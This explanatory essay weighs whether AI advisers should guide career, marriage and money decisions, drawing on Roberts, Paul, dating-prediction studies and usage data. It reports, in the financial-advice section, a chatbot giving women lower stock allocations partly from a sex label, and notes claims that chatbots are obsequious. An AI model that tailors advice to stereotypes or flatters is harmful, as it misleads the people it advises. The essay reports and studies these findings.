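# Should people let AI advisers guide major life decisions such as career and marriage?

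## Why Russ Roberts thinks life's biggest choices cannot be calculated

People facing a big decision have long asked a parent, a priest or a friend who has been through it what to do. Many now also ask a chatbot, a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language, whether to take a job, end a relationship or have a child. The best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to produce a fitting answer to almost any request.

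Whether people should let an AI adviser (a general chatbot or specialised system that someone consults about their own life) guide them depends on what "guide" means. Such an adviser can attempt four separate tasks. It can supply facts, such as what the new post pays or how long a divorce takes. It can forecast outcomes, such as how likely people in that post are to quit within two years. It can ask questions that get a person to notice what they actually want, or give a verdict on which option to take. An argument against letting it do one of these may not apply to the other three.

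Russ Roberts, an economist who is president of Shalem College in Jerusalem and hosts the podcast EconTalk, thinks no formula can settle life's biggest choices. His book *Wild Problems* (Penguin Random House) came out in August 2022, a few months before the public release of ChatGPT. It therefore criticizes apps, surveys and lists of pros and cons, and anyone who wants to use it against chatbots has to extend the argument.

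### The method Roberts learned

Roberts trained at the University of Chicago, where his teachers saw economics almost as a religion that applied to all of life, he told The Hub, a Canadian publication. They taught him to think in terms of trade-offs and opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another, and that nothing has infinite value. He later turned away from this view, which surprised people enough that his friend Michael Munger asked him whether he remembered "exactly when you stopped being an economist", as Munger recounts in his review *Wild Problems* (2023).

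Philosophers call the exact form of the method expected utility theory. The philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, lays out the steps. Take one option. List the outcomes it could lead to, judge how much you would value each and how probable each is, multiply value by probability, and add up the products. For an option A with n possible outcomes:

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

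Each p is the probability of an outcome if you choose A, and each u is its value to you. You calculate the total for every option and choose the one with the highest. A list of pros and cons is a rough version of this method. Benjamin Franklin's "Moral or Prudential Algebra", in which he weighted each item, is slightly more precise.

All four of an adviser's jobs fit the scheme. Facts fill in the options and outcomes, forecasts supply the probabilities, questions help a person settle the values, and the verdict follows by arithmetic. If the scheme worked for marriage, a well-informed machine might run it better than the couple could.

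Roberts's favourite example of the scheme failing is Charles Darwin, who listed reasons for and against marrying. His reasons in favour included children, God willing, and his reasons against included the fear that a wife who disliked London would condemn him to "banishment & degradation" as an idle fool in the country. Justin Petrovich, a statistician who reviewed the book in 2023, notes that the cons seemed far more numerous and weighty than the pros. Darwin nevertheless wrote three times beneath the list that he should marry, and added "Q.E.D.", the mathematician's mark for a finished proof. Roberts thinks Darwin, a great scientist, recognised that his usual methods did not fit the question.

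The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L.A. Paul offer a milder reading in *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022). They think Darwin was only "spitballing ideas to himself" and that the decision was his all along. If so, the list was meant to prompt his thinking rather than give him a verdict, and it may have served that purpose well.

### Tame problems and wild ones

Roberts explains Darwin's leap by dividing problems into two kinds. A tame problem, such as getting from Toronto to Detroit, has a clear goal, and people can make steady progress on it with data and method. A wild problem is a choice in which the right option isn't obvious, people can't know the pleasures and pains of each option until they have taken it, and the option they take shapes who they become. Wild problems include whether to marry and whom, whether to have children, which career to follow and where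 to live.

One reason is that some of the pleasures and pains of a major choice are hidden from the person making it. Roberts told The Hub about a young woman who wanted to know what motherhood was like, so she strapped on a robot baby of eight or ten pounds that woke up and had to be fed. She learned something about lost sleep, but he thinks she could not learn what matters most to parents afterwards, which is how a child changes their sense of who they are and what gives them pleasure. His small example is the minivan, which horrifies people before they have children and afterwards seems possibly too small. People imagining parenthood tend to picture nappies and football goals, which turn out to be minor.

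Roberts objects to relying on surveys of people who have already chosen, because a survey describes an average and the person deciding needs to know what will be good for "the actual you". Arnold Kling, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib, gives an example of how a survey could mislead. Childless people in their thirties might report more happiness than parents of the same age, but they may have rated their mood that afternoon rather than their decision. They may also be happy because they go skiing, which doesn't help a reader who cannot ski. The same survey taken at seventy, when the parents may have grandchildren, might show the opposite result.

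All of this is fair, but it shows only that averages need careful handling. Bloom and Paul, who have their own doubts about calculation, give the best answer to anyone who would go further. They imagine Perverse Man, whose tastes are the reverse of everyone else's, so that the best-reviewed hotel in Cancún would make him miserable. No such person exists, though people do differ in particular tastes. One of them dislikes cheese and so has good reason to ignore some restaurant ratings. But a person with no special information about how they differ from others should start from what happened to the others. How well such evidence applies to careers and marriages is an empirical question.

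Roberts's more original objection is that comparing options by formula requires reducing everything that matters in a life to a single number, which he thinks loses the important part. He distinguishes happiness, by which he means day-to-day pleasure and pain, from flourishing, a life that goes well as a whole and includes integrity, purpose, dignity and belonging. He says parenthood may bring more unhappy days than happy ones, yet most parents he knows would still not change a thing.

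Roberts illustrates this with the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates one at a time, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best of them. The mathematical solution is to reject roughly the first 37 per cent, then take the first candidate who is better than all of those. This works only if the employer can rank any two candidates. Roberts doubts that anyone can rank possible spouses this way, because a spouse is a matrix of virtues and vices, and "best" has no clear meaning for a matrix.

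Roberts denies that a partial calculation is better than none. He told The Hub that using the ordinary tools on a wild problem is often a step in the wrong direction, like searching for your keys under a streetlight because the light is good there. Whether he is right depends on whether the things left out favor one option. If both options offered equal meaning and purpose, a calculation that ignored them would still favor the right one. But the choice to have children probably does affect how much meaning and purpose a person has. Bloom and Paul cite some evidence, much disputed, that parents have fewer pleasant experiences than non-parents but more meaningful lives, so counting only pleasant moments would be biased against having children.

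But researchers learned this by asking parents about meaning. Flourishing is harder to measure than pleasure, and a seven-point scale surely misses a lot of it, but data can capture some of it, though Roberts sometimes suggests otherwise. His argument is stronger against calculations that count the wrong things than against calculation in general. A sceptical reviewer for Law & Liberty's *The Economics of Life* found the whole thesis to be common sense and wondered who these narrow utilitarians were supposed to be. Software that ranked jobs by average reported satisfaction would take the narrow utilitarian approach that Roberts criticises.

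### What Roberts advises instead

Roberts's first rule is "Privilege your principles." As his mother's ninetieth birthday approached, he believed a son should travel from Jerusalem to Memphis for the party no matter how much fun he had to give up, so he didn't try to weigh one against the other. He moved to Israel for a similar reason. He had been happy in his old job and didn't expect to regret staying, but running a college that taught great books in small classes felt like a calling.

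The rule has limits, which Roberts partly admits. He said he might have skipped Memphis if his wife had been receiving an honour the same day, which would have put two infinite values in conflict. He offers no way to settle such conflicts, yet many wild problems are conflicts of this kind, such as when one partner's career competes with the other's, or the needs of ageing parents compete with children's schooling. He also did some ordinary forecasting before he moved to Israel. He had visited at least a dozen times, and he says he would probably not have gone to an equally unusual college in Bulgaria. So he did consider facts and forecasts, at least to rule out anything horrific.

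Roberts also tells people to try things out where they can ("Test-drive the car") and to give tradition some weight. Authority, religion and custom once settled most of these questions, but "What was once destiny is now a decision," as Dan Hugger quotes him in *Unlocking the Mystery of Your Wildest Problems* (Religion & Liberty Online). Trying things out is good advice for choosing a city or a trade, but it does little for the decision to have a first child, as the robot baby shows. Petrovich admires the book overall but found that its last third turned into self-help and platitudes.

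Roberts thinks "mistake" is the wrong word for a wild choice that turned out badly, because the chooser could not have known it would. This view is kind to people who went to law school and hated it, but it goes too far. A student who never asked a lawyer what the work was like missed something knowable, and a good adviser would have said so.

### Becoming a vampire

The most difficult obstacle Roberts raises to calculating such choices comes from L.A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Its first chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, asks whether you should accept a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and forever. All your friends have done it. They drink only the blood of cows and chickens, and they say life has a meaning it never had before, but that they can't really explain it to a human. Roberts jokes that "Surveys of vampires reveal a high degree of happiness."

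The vampire example combines two problems, which Paul separates with a simpler case. Someone choosing breakfast in Thailand can have pineapple, which they know and like, or durian, which some people call ambrosia and others compare to kissing a dead rat. If they have never tasted durian, they can't know what it is like for them, so they can't choose by comparing the two tastes. Paul calls tasting it an epistemic transformation because it teaches them something they could not have learned without the experience, though this hardly matters at breakfast. Becoming a vampire is also a personal transformation, because it changes what the person cares about. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative, and thinks having a first child is one.

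She argues that people naturally make big choices by imagining what each future would be like for them and picking the one they prefer. To do that rationally, they need some idea of each future's value, but they can learn the value of a transformative experience only afterwards. They therefore cannot fill in the u in the formula, either for accepting the experience or for declining it. Even if they could, the experience might replace the preferences they were using to judge it. Villiger notes that decision theory has no rule for how much weight to give future preferences against present ones.

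Philosophers have replied to both halves of the argument. Against the first, some argue that reports from people who have been through an experience can make the choice rational. On this view, a childless person who hears a thousand parents describe what happened to them can make an informed choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Bloom and, separately, Dougherty and colleagues among those who defend testimony in this way. Paul accepts that testimony is informative but thinks it is incomplete. She also distrusts its source, because the vampires who recommend the change now have vampires' preferences.

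Villiger adds a technical difficulty for any machine built to do the job. In the theory, each person's utilities have their own scale. Converting Celsius into Fahrenheit requires two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and nobody has found two experiences that fix one person's scale of value against another's. Knowing that parenthood gave someone else a utility of 40 is therefore useless on its own. He concedes that verbal ratings, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", require less, but still concludes that AI cannot close the gap in transformative choices. That conclusion seems right for the exact theory, but nearly everyone decides with rough comparisons and can learn more from testimony than the theory allows.

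### When the weights change

The second half of Paul's argument is harder to answer with more information. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave a demanding job for one that pays less but lets her go home at four. She scores each option out of ten on income and on family time, and her scores are perfectly accurate. She currently gives income a weight of 0.7 and family time 0.3. If she leaves, a year of school runs and long evenings will reverse those weights.

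| Option | Income | Family time | Total with present weights | Total with weights held after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Leave | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Staying scores higher by her present weights, 6.8 to 5.5, but leaving scores higher by the weights she would hold after leaving, 7.5 to 5.2. She will probably be content either way, because the choice will partly shape the person who judges it. Comparing 7.5 with 6.8 doesn't settle the matter, since the two numbers come from different sets of values and a point may not mean the same in both. Even with more accurate scores, such as knowing that family time after leaving will really be a 9.2, she still would not know which weights should count.

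The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a solution in 2019. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as if they were separate people who must be dealt with fairly. Each self gets some weight, and the best option is the one that scores highest when their views are combined. In the example, if past selves are left out and the woman's present self and the self who has left get equal weight, each good is weighted 0.5 and leaving wins, 6.5 to 6. Staying wins only if her present self gets more than about 64 per cent of the weight.

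So the proposal does give an answer, which Paul's critics usually don't. But it needs the size of that share as an input, and no data set contains it. Anyone who advises the woman to leave or stay has taken a position, knowingly or not, on whether a self who will exist only if she leaves should get a say in the decision.

Paul's own answer is that a person can ask whether they want to discover who they will become, rather than which future would be nicest. They have that preference now, so they can act on it without knowing how the experience feels. Roberts similarly tells people to think about who they aspire to be. This reply is attractive, but it can favour either option. The woman in the example may want to become someone who puts her family first, and may equally want to be someone who stuck with difficult work.

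Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, thinks the focus on later experience is misplaced. In her view, ordinary rational choice can handle choices that are followed by a transforming event, and the interesting choices are those where choosing itself transforms the person. Her wider theory, as Villiger describes it, covers options that are "on a par", meaning so different in kind that neither is better, yet they are not equal. A student for whom medicine and philosophy are on a par has to commit to one, and committing creates a reason for choosing it. The student might, for example, commit to being someone who takes responsibility for other people's health. Villiger thinks an AI adviser can help by asking good questions, or even by suggesting a reason that the student recognises and adopts, but simply doing whatever the chatbot says would not count as committing.

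### Does the argument forbid delegation?

Strictly taken, Paul's argument rules out only one way of calculating, whether a person uses a pencil or a supercomputer. It does not show that handing the decision over is impossible or even irrational. Paul acknowledges that people can decide impersonally, from facts about how others respond, but she objects that this is an unsatisfying way to settle one's own future.

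In their joint chapter, she and Bloom imagine an economist with a job offer who hires a benevolent AI. It studies masses of data about her, works out which job people like her have enjoyed most, accepts that one and declines the other. In a second version, the AI gives her the same numbers and she makes the decision herself. Both dislike the first arrangement because they think people are happier when they make their own decisions. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable with the second, but Paul doubts it because the economist has still not imagined herself living either life.

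Her strongest point is about an AI choosing a career for someone who would rate life as a dentist at +4 and life as a pianist at +2. An adviser that maximises happiness would recommend dentistry, but it may be replacing the person's present preferences with new ones that are easier to satisfy, and nobody could tell this from the ratings alone. Bloom replies that people want lives with happiness, purpose and meaning, and don't think of choosing a career as replacing one self with another. She and Bloom agree that researchers can test what people want from a decision. Neither objects to facts or forecasts, and both want the person to make the final decision.

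### From maps to chatbots

In EconTalk's *Russ Roberts and Mike Munger on Wild Problems*, Roberts points out that Waze and Google Maps can find the best route to a place but cannot determine whether to go there. The comparison fits chatbots less well, because they can also discuss the destination and will name one if asked. Petrovich read Roberts's book in the months after ChatGPT appeared and took it as a corrective to the belief that anything can be optimised, but he said little about what a conversation might add to a calculation. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, made a different objection to running one's life by algorithms trained on happiness data, which is that they do not care about the person as a friend does. That seems a poor reason to refuse a fact or a forecast, which can be useful without such care, but it has more force against a verdict on what to do.

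Roberts has talked about AI a good deal, but he does not appear to have directly addressed whether anyone should consult a chatbot about a marriage or a career. He comes closest in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen on EconTalk (2026), which is mainly about universities. He is enthusiastic about AI for tame problems, and would never pick a human driver over a driverless car. He also admires the way a chatbot can keep explaining something indefinitely. But he doubts that AI will be good at the trade-offs involved in governing, or that it can give students the wisdom they get from struggling with a text together, as when some of them read the *Iliad* after coming home from a war. He also called AI "awfully obsequious", and Cowen answered that users can change that very easily.

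One aside in that conversation is more relevant to the four jobs than anything Roberts says about machines. He suggested that companies that hire consultants are paying for the chance to talk to human beings about their organisation and react to what an outsider notices, rather than for the report, which is often not very good. Cowen agreed, and thought consulting firms could do this with a third of the staff.

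## What data can and cannot predict about a career or a marriage

In May 2022, three months before Roberts's book came out, the former Google data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz published *Don't Trust Your Gut*, which gives nearly the opposite advice. He told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that he wanted a "Moneyball" approach to big decisions, after the baseball team that used statistics to find good players scouts had overlooked. He thinks people usually do whatever feels about right instead. This comparison is the strongest part of his case, because even if data on careers and marriages are poor, people who ignore them are still forecasting, but only from a few friends, some films and their own mood.

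Some of his evidence is also better than the surveys Roberts complains about. Mappiness, an app from researchers at the London School of Economics, asked tens of thousands of users at random moments how happy they were and what they were doing. The researchers could compare the same person gardening on Sunday and answering email on Monday, so it hardly matters whether gardeners are cheerful people to begin with. Roberts could fairly reply that this measures happiness and leaves out flourishing. A bigger limit is that the method needs people who move back and forth between the things compared, which few people do with having children.

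The Quantified Self movement has the same strength and the same limit. Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine started it in 2007 for people who record their own sleep, diet, mood, exercise or working hours and meet to share what they learned. A member might want to know whether afternoon coffee shortens her sleep, which normally varies by about 50 minutes from night to night. If she has coffee on thirty days and none on another thirty, in random order, she can estimate the average difference with a standard error of about 13 minutes, so she would probably detect a real loss of half an hour. This avoids Roberts's objection to averages, because she doesn't need to resemble anybody else.

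A person who marries has one observation and nothing to compare it with, and she may want different things by the time she knows how the marriage turned out. Tracking can still help with part of a big decision. She could learn something about her current job from six months of notes on her mood at work, but little about a job she has been offered.

### A formula for careers

The best-known attempt to choose careers by evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people who want their work to do good. Its name is the number of working hours in a career, which Benjamin Todd calculates in *80,000 Hours* as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The *Introduction* to the charity's online guide says that you can find a study to "prove" almost anything, so the team tried to rely on meta-analyses, which pool many studies, and on expert consensus.

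The method begins with which problem to work on. A problem scores well if it is large in scale, neglected by others and solvable (or "tractable"). These can be defined so that they multiply into one quantity:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The middle terms cancel. The first bracket is scale and the second is solvability. The last is neglectedness, because one more person adds a larger percentage to a small field than to a crowded one.

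The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives a separate formula for comparing jobs in its entry on the career framework. The formula adds the impact of a role, the career capital the role builds (skills, contacts and reputation) and supportive conditions, then multiplies the sum by personal fit, meaning how well the person would do in that job. 80,000 Hours counts engaging work, likeable colleagues, salary and hours as supportive conditions.

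Because fit is multiplied by the sum of the other three factors, a modest error in fit can change which job scores higher, and fit is the hardest number to know in advance. Suppose a policy job scores 20 on the three added factors and a teaching job scores 14. If someone's fit is estimated at 0.5 for policy and 0.9 for teaching, teaching wins by 12.6 to 10. If their true fit for policy is 0.7, policy wins by 14 to 12.6.

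80,000 Hours warns in its guide that people predict their own fit badly, that gut feeling and career quizzes are weak predictors, and that even the tests employers use leave much of later performance unexplained. It therefore recommends small experiments, starting with the quickest. A person reads about the field for an hour or two, talks to someone who works in it, then to several more people, then tries a project lasting a few weeks, and only after that commits for months or years. These steps add a timetable to Roberts's advice to "Test-drive the car." An AI adviser could help at nearly every step by supplying the reading, suggesting whom to talk to and proposing a small project, without having to forecast whether the person will thrive.

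The two differ over values. Roberts took the job in Jerusalem because it felt like a calling, whereas the problem formula assumes that the good done in one field can be measured against the good done in another. For that comparison, the planning worksheet from 80,000 Hours suggests either doing your own research or finding someone whose judgement you trust and adjusting their views to fit your values. It offers the charity's own list as one place to start. A copy of that list ranks preventing an AI-related catastrophe first, ahead of pandemics and nuclear war. The ranking may be right, but a reader who adopts it accepts a moral judgement as well as the facts.

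### Google's advice on two suitors

In *Homo Deus* (English edition, 2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines a woman asking Google which of two suitors, John or Paul, she should choose. Google uses her emails, her heart rate on every date and data on millions of other relationships. It recommends John, with an 87 per cent probability that she will be more satisfied with him in the long run. It adds that she was hoping for Paul because he is better looking, and that she gives looks a weight of 35 per cent when they deserve 14.

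Harari is describing dataism here, not recommending it, though people sometimes quote this as his recommendation. Dataism is his name for the belief that the universe consists of flows of data and that anything's worth lies in what it contributes to processing them. He warns that people who hold this belief may hand over their authority to algorithms, and he calls for people to examine it critically.

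The number 87 is invented, and research on couples gives an idea of how far it is from anything available now. Suppose speed daters give each other an average of 5 out of 9. Anna is easily pleased and gives an average of 6, while Ben is less popular and receives an average of 4. Her generosity and his unpopularity cancel out, so we would expect her to give him a 5. If she gives him an 8, the extra 3 points are specific to the two of them. To recommend John to this woman in particular, Google would have to predict the equivalent of those 3 points for the two of them, and not only how popular John is.

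Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), tried to predict romantic desire among 350 American undergraduates at 15 speed-dating events. The students filled in a half-hour questionnaire covering more than a hundred traits and preferences, from personality and values to what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each had about a dozen four-minute dates and rated their desire for every partner. The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages thousands of decision trees and can find combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for.

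Predicting happiness within a relationship requires different data. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) pooled 43 data sets from 29 laboratories, with 11,196 couples followed for 14 months on average. They applied the same method to measures taken at the start. The table gives the main results of both studies as a share of variance explained, where 100 per cent is perfect prediction and zero is no better than guessing the average for everyone.

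| What the researchers predicted | What they used | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| How much a speed dater desires others in general | Questionnaire before the event | 5–18% |
| How much others desire that speed dater in general | Questionnaire before the event | 18–27% |
| How much one person especially desires another | Both people's questionnaires | −5% to 1% |
| How much one person especially desires another | Impressions after the date | 16–29% |
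| A partner's satisfaction at the start | That partner's view of the relationship | 45% |
| A partner's satisfaction at the end | That partner's view of the relationship at the start | 18% |
| Change in satisfaction | Any combination of measures | 5% at most |

The third row matters most for matchmaking. One person's special desire for another was the largest of the three components, at about a third of all the variation, and the questionnaires could not predict it at all. The method itself was able to detect such desire. It did so when the researchers added impressions from after the date, above all whether people felt chemistry, and it also found such effects in artificial data where the researchers had planted them.

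Chemistry may still be predictable. Joel and colleagues allow that it may come from many tiny interactions between traits, which would take many thousands of daters to detect. Their students were also nearly all about twenty. In a wider population, age, religion and class would probably predict quite a lot about who wants whom, but people hardly need an algorithm to see that.

The 45 per cent in the couples study is less encouraging than it looks, because the best predictors included how committed people thought their partner was and how lucky they felt to have them. Someone who feels very lucky to have her husband is likely to say she is satisfied with him, and she could report neither feeling before they met. Even with the 18 per cent for later satisfaction, the typical error of a forecast is only about 9 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average. The researchers could barely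 predict whose relationship would get better or worse, which is what a person wondering whether to leave most wants to know.

Stephens-Davidowitz builds his chapter "The AI Marriage" on this study. He argues that single people compete for partners with looks, height and impressive jobs, which do little for later happiness, and would do better to look for someone who is content with life. The study offers only thin support for this advice, though it seems sensible. A partner's traits explained about 5 per cent of a person's satisfaction, compared with 19 per cent for the person's own traits. All the couples were also already together, so the relationship may have caused some of their contentment. The results better support the more modest conclusion that someone unhappy before a relationship shouldn't count on a partner to make them happy.

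Newer work has softened the 2017 result a little. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, asked 10,358 people in 43 countries what they wanted in a partner and how they felt about an actual one. People did prefer partners who matched their ideals across 35 traits, with a standardised effect of 0.19. But nearly everyone wants someone kind and clever, and after the researchers allowed for that shared taste, the effect fell to 0.11. The effect was about the same size for people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began, so hindsight doesn't seem to explain it. The researchers also found that people, especially women, underrate how much looks matter to them, which is a problem for any service that begins by asking customers what they want.

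A study described in *Why opposites don't attract* (Dolan, 2026) links shared political views to greater satisfaction, but it also depends on how people already in a relationship see their partner. The missing research would measure people before they meet and then follow them into marriage. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) began to fill the early part of this gap by tracking 208 single people's feelings about 1,065 potential partners over seven months.

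### What the AI matchmakers offer

The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) explains that dating companies have turned to AI partly because they are losing users. Hinge learns from which people its users like, skip and exchange numbers with. Match Group, which owns Hinge and Tinder, told investors in 2025 that a new AI algorithm had raised matches and exchanges of contact details on Hinge by about 15 per cent. Tinder's Chemistry feature asks users questions and, with their permission, scans the photos on their phones for clues about their interests. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, suggested in 2024 that people's AI "concierges" might one day go on dates with each other and report back. *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)*, from the trade site SEXTECHGUIDE, reports that Bumble has since been sold for $1.3 billion, a fraction of its value when it went public.

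The newer companies promise more. Justin McLeod, who founded Hinge, has raised $18 million for Overtone, an app meant to replace profiles and swiping with an AI that chooses the date (Imperatrice, 2026, *Le créateur de Hinge lance une app où l'IA choisit votre date*). SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* called the plan vague. Known, which interviews its users by voice, held a party where guests opened envelopes to learn whom the AI had picked for them. In Singapore, FirstDate matches government workers by algorithm, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26*.

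None of these companies appears to have published evidence that its matches lead to happier or longer relationships than chance introductions would. Hinge's 15 per cent is a real outcome, but an app can raise the number of matches by showing everyone more popular people, and popularity is the part of attraction that questionnaires could already predict. Behavioural data may do better than questionnaires, and companies with millions of users could detect interactions too small to find in a sample of 350 students, but outsiders won't know unless the companies publish their results.

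Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Wolfe Herd's idea in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* They used recordings of strangers who talked by video for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. They built an AI "twin" of each of 710 people from that person's other calls, let the twins of 355 pairs talk, and had a language model predict from the conversation how much the real pair had liked each other. The predictions correlated with real liking at 0.277, compared with 0.242 for questionnaires and 0.321 when the model read the real conversation. The correlation was 0.330 when questionnaires were combined with a simple record of how much each person usually liked others and was liked by them.

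After they allowed for that record, a correlation of 0.156 remained, and it disappeared when they swapped in a different pair's conversation. This correlation may be the pair-specific signal that the speed-dating study could not find. It is very small, however, and some of it may still reflect a person's general likeability, which a few past calls measure only roughly. Liking a stranger on a video call is also very different from wanting to marry them. Most versions of the twins correctly identified which of two people had liked the other more in only 53 or 54 per cent of pairs.

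Attempts to predict the results of real speed dates have done no better. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) simulated dates between participants in an earlier Columbia University study. Its system ranked a pair who had matched above a pair who had not about 60 per cent of the time, and an ordinary regression did so 61 per cent of the time. The system did far better on divorce, but the regression was nearly perfect there too, and the questionnaires came from people who had already divorced or were still married. *CogniPair* (2025) describes digital twins of all 551 Columbia daters. *Cognibit* (2026) uses the same data to test a compatibility score that takes less computation, and the score became more accurate when its designers removed personality similarity from it. The regression that *Cognibit* lists at 75 per cent accuracy used ratings the daters gave after they had met.

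The evidence favours using dating services for introductions, then meeting in person to judge the match. A few minutes together provide information about compatibility that no questionnaire has supplied.

### Saving, where economists agree on the goal

Saving differs from career and marriage because economists broadly agree on what good saving looks like over a lifetime. They recommend that people keep emergency savings, spread their investments widely, hold fewer shares as they age and keep their spending fairly steady when their income varies. This is close to what Roberts calls a tame problem, so researchers can check an AI's advice against a standard.

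In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot about their finances, spending and investments. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 until death or age 90. For each year of a simulated life, the program chose a message written by someone of similar age, income and employment, changed the figures to match the simulated person's, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into amounts to spend and invest. The program then drew that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns, and repeated the process for the next year.

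In one example, a simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. His assigned message came from a respondent who wanted to go out more without giving up savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. Under this plan, he would spend $44,378 and save $17,845 for the year.

Following such advice would have helped most of the people who wrote the messages. A third of them owned no shares, while nearly all the simulated people invested in shares. More than a fifth of the writers in every age group had less than $10,000, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by the age of 30. The chatbot also raised matters that users had left out. It mentioned keeping money within easy reach in 84 per cent of its answers, though only 6 per cent of respondents had brought this up.

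The standard also let the researchers identify mistakes. The advice fit their economic model only if people valued next year's spending slightly more than this year's, with a yearly weight of 1.034, when a normal weight is below 1. In retirement, over 98 per cent of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4 per cent of savings, an old rule of thumb, so people died with money they could have enjoyed. When a job loss cut income by about half, recommended spending fell by about as much, although the emergency fund was meant to cover such a loss. A prompt that gave the person's complete finances and asked for lifetime planning lowered the weight to 0.990 and reduced the fall in spending, but the chatbot still did not rebalance portfolios. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

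"The way you write the questions matters a ton," de Silva says in Blumberg's *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (2026). With luck in jobs and markets held equal, messages from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7 per cent less wealth at 60, about $100,000. Messages from people who got at least one question wrong on a financial literacy test led to 4.1 per cent less, and so did messages from women compared with men. Even when the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points.

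To test whether the chatbot treated women differently, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that gave no clue to the writer's sex and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". When a message was both written by a woman and labelled as hers, the chatbot recommended a share of diversified stocks that was 1.5 percentage points lower in a single year. About two-thirds of this difference came from what women wrote and a third from the label alone. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) notes that the label's effect could reflect a reasonable guess about women's circumstances or a bias from the training data. Even if everyone agreed on a theory of saving, the right share of stocks would depend partly on how much risk a person wants to take, and the chatbot inferred this from a woman's sex when it could have asked her.

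## How chatbots answer people who ask what to do with their lives

Economists can assess a chatbot's advice on saving because they broadly agree on the goal. There is no agreed answer to whether a particular woman should leave her husband, but many people ask chatbots such questions, though the number depends a good deal on what one counts.

### How many people ask

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counted such requests fairly strictly. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users. An automated classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. This left 37,657 conversations, about 6 per cent of the 639,000.

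In the research behind OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, only 1.9 per cent of messages fell under relationships and personal reflection. On 29 November 2026 The New York Times reported a much higher figure, from an internal OpenAI document that an employee had shared with the newspaper. According to Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figures.

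| Source | What the researchers counted | Seeking life advice | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Claude conversations asking "what should I do?" | 6% | about 0.7% |
| OpenAI's internal document, reported November 2026 | ChatGPT conversations seeking life advice | about 15% | about 7% |
| OpenAI's usage study, September 2025 | ChatGPT messages, sorted by topic | no such category | 1.9% |

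These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 study gave each message a single topic, so a request for help with a text to an ex-boyfriend could count as writing, and a question about changing jobs as practical guidance. It also counted messages rather than people, so somebody who sent forty messages about a breakup counted forty times as much as somebody who sent one. Claude's users also differ from ChatGPT's, and many use it for programming. OpenAI has not published its definition of life advice. If it includes questions like how to become more confident, Anthropic's test would have missed some of them.

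The share of requests counted as advice depends on how broadly the category is defined. Practical advice made up 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT requests in the OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, but the similar category in the 2025 study included tutoring and workout plans. Even the smallest figure, 1.9 per cent, amounts to more than 45 million of the roughly 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT's users sent each day in mid-2025.

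The best surveys of how many people use chatbots this way come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that about half use chatbots and one in ten uses them for emotional support. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20 per cent of adults under 30 use chatbots for "emotional support or advice", compared with 2 per cent of those 65 and over. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had done so by the autumn of 2025.

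The wording of Pew's question probably keeps its figure low, since a person who asks whether to accept a job in Denver may not think of that as emotional support. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a quarter of American adults surveyed in April said they had used AI for "advice on a personal matter", and half said they would not consider it.

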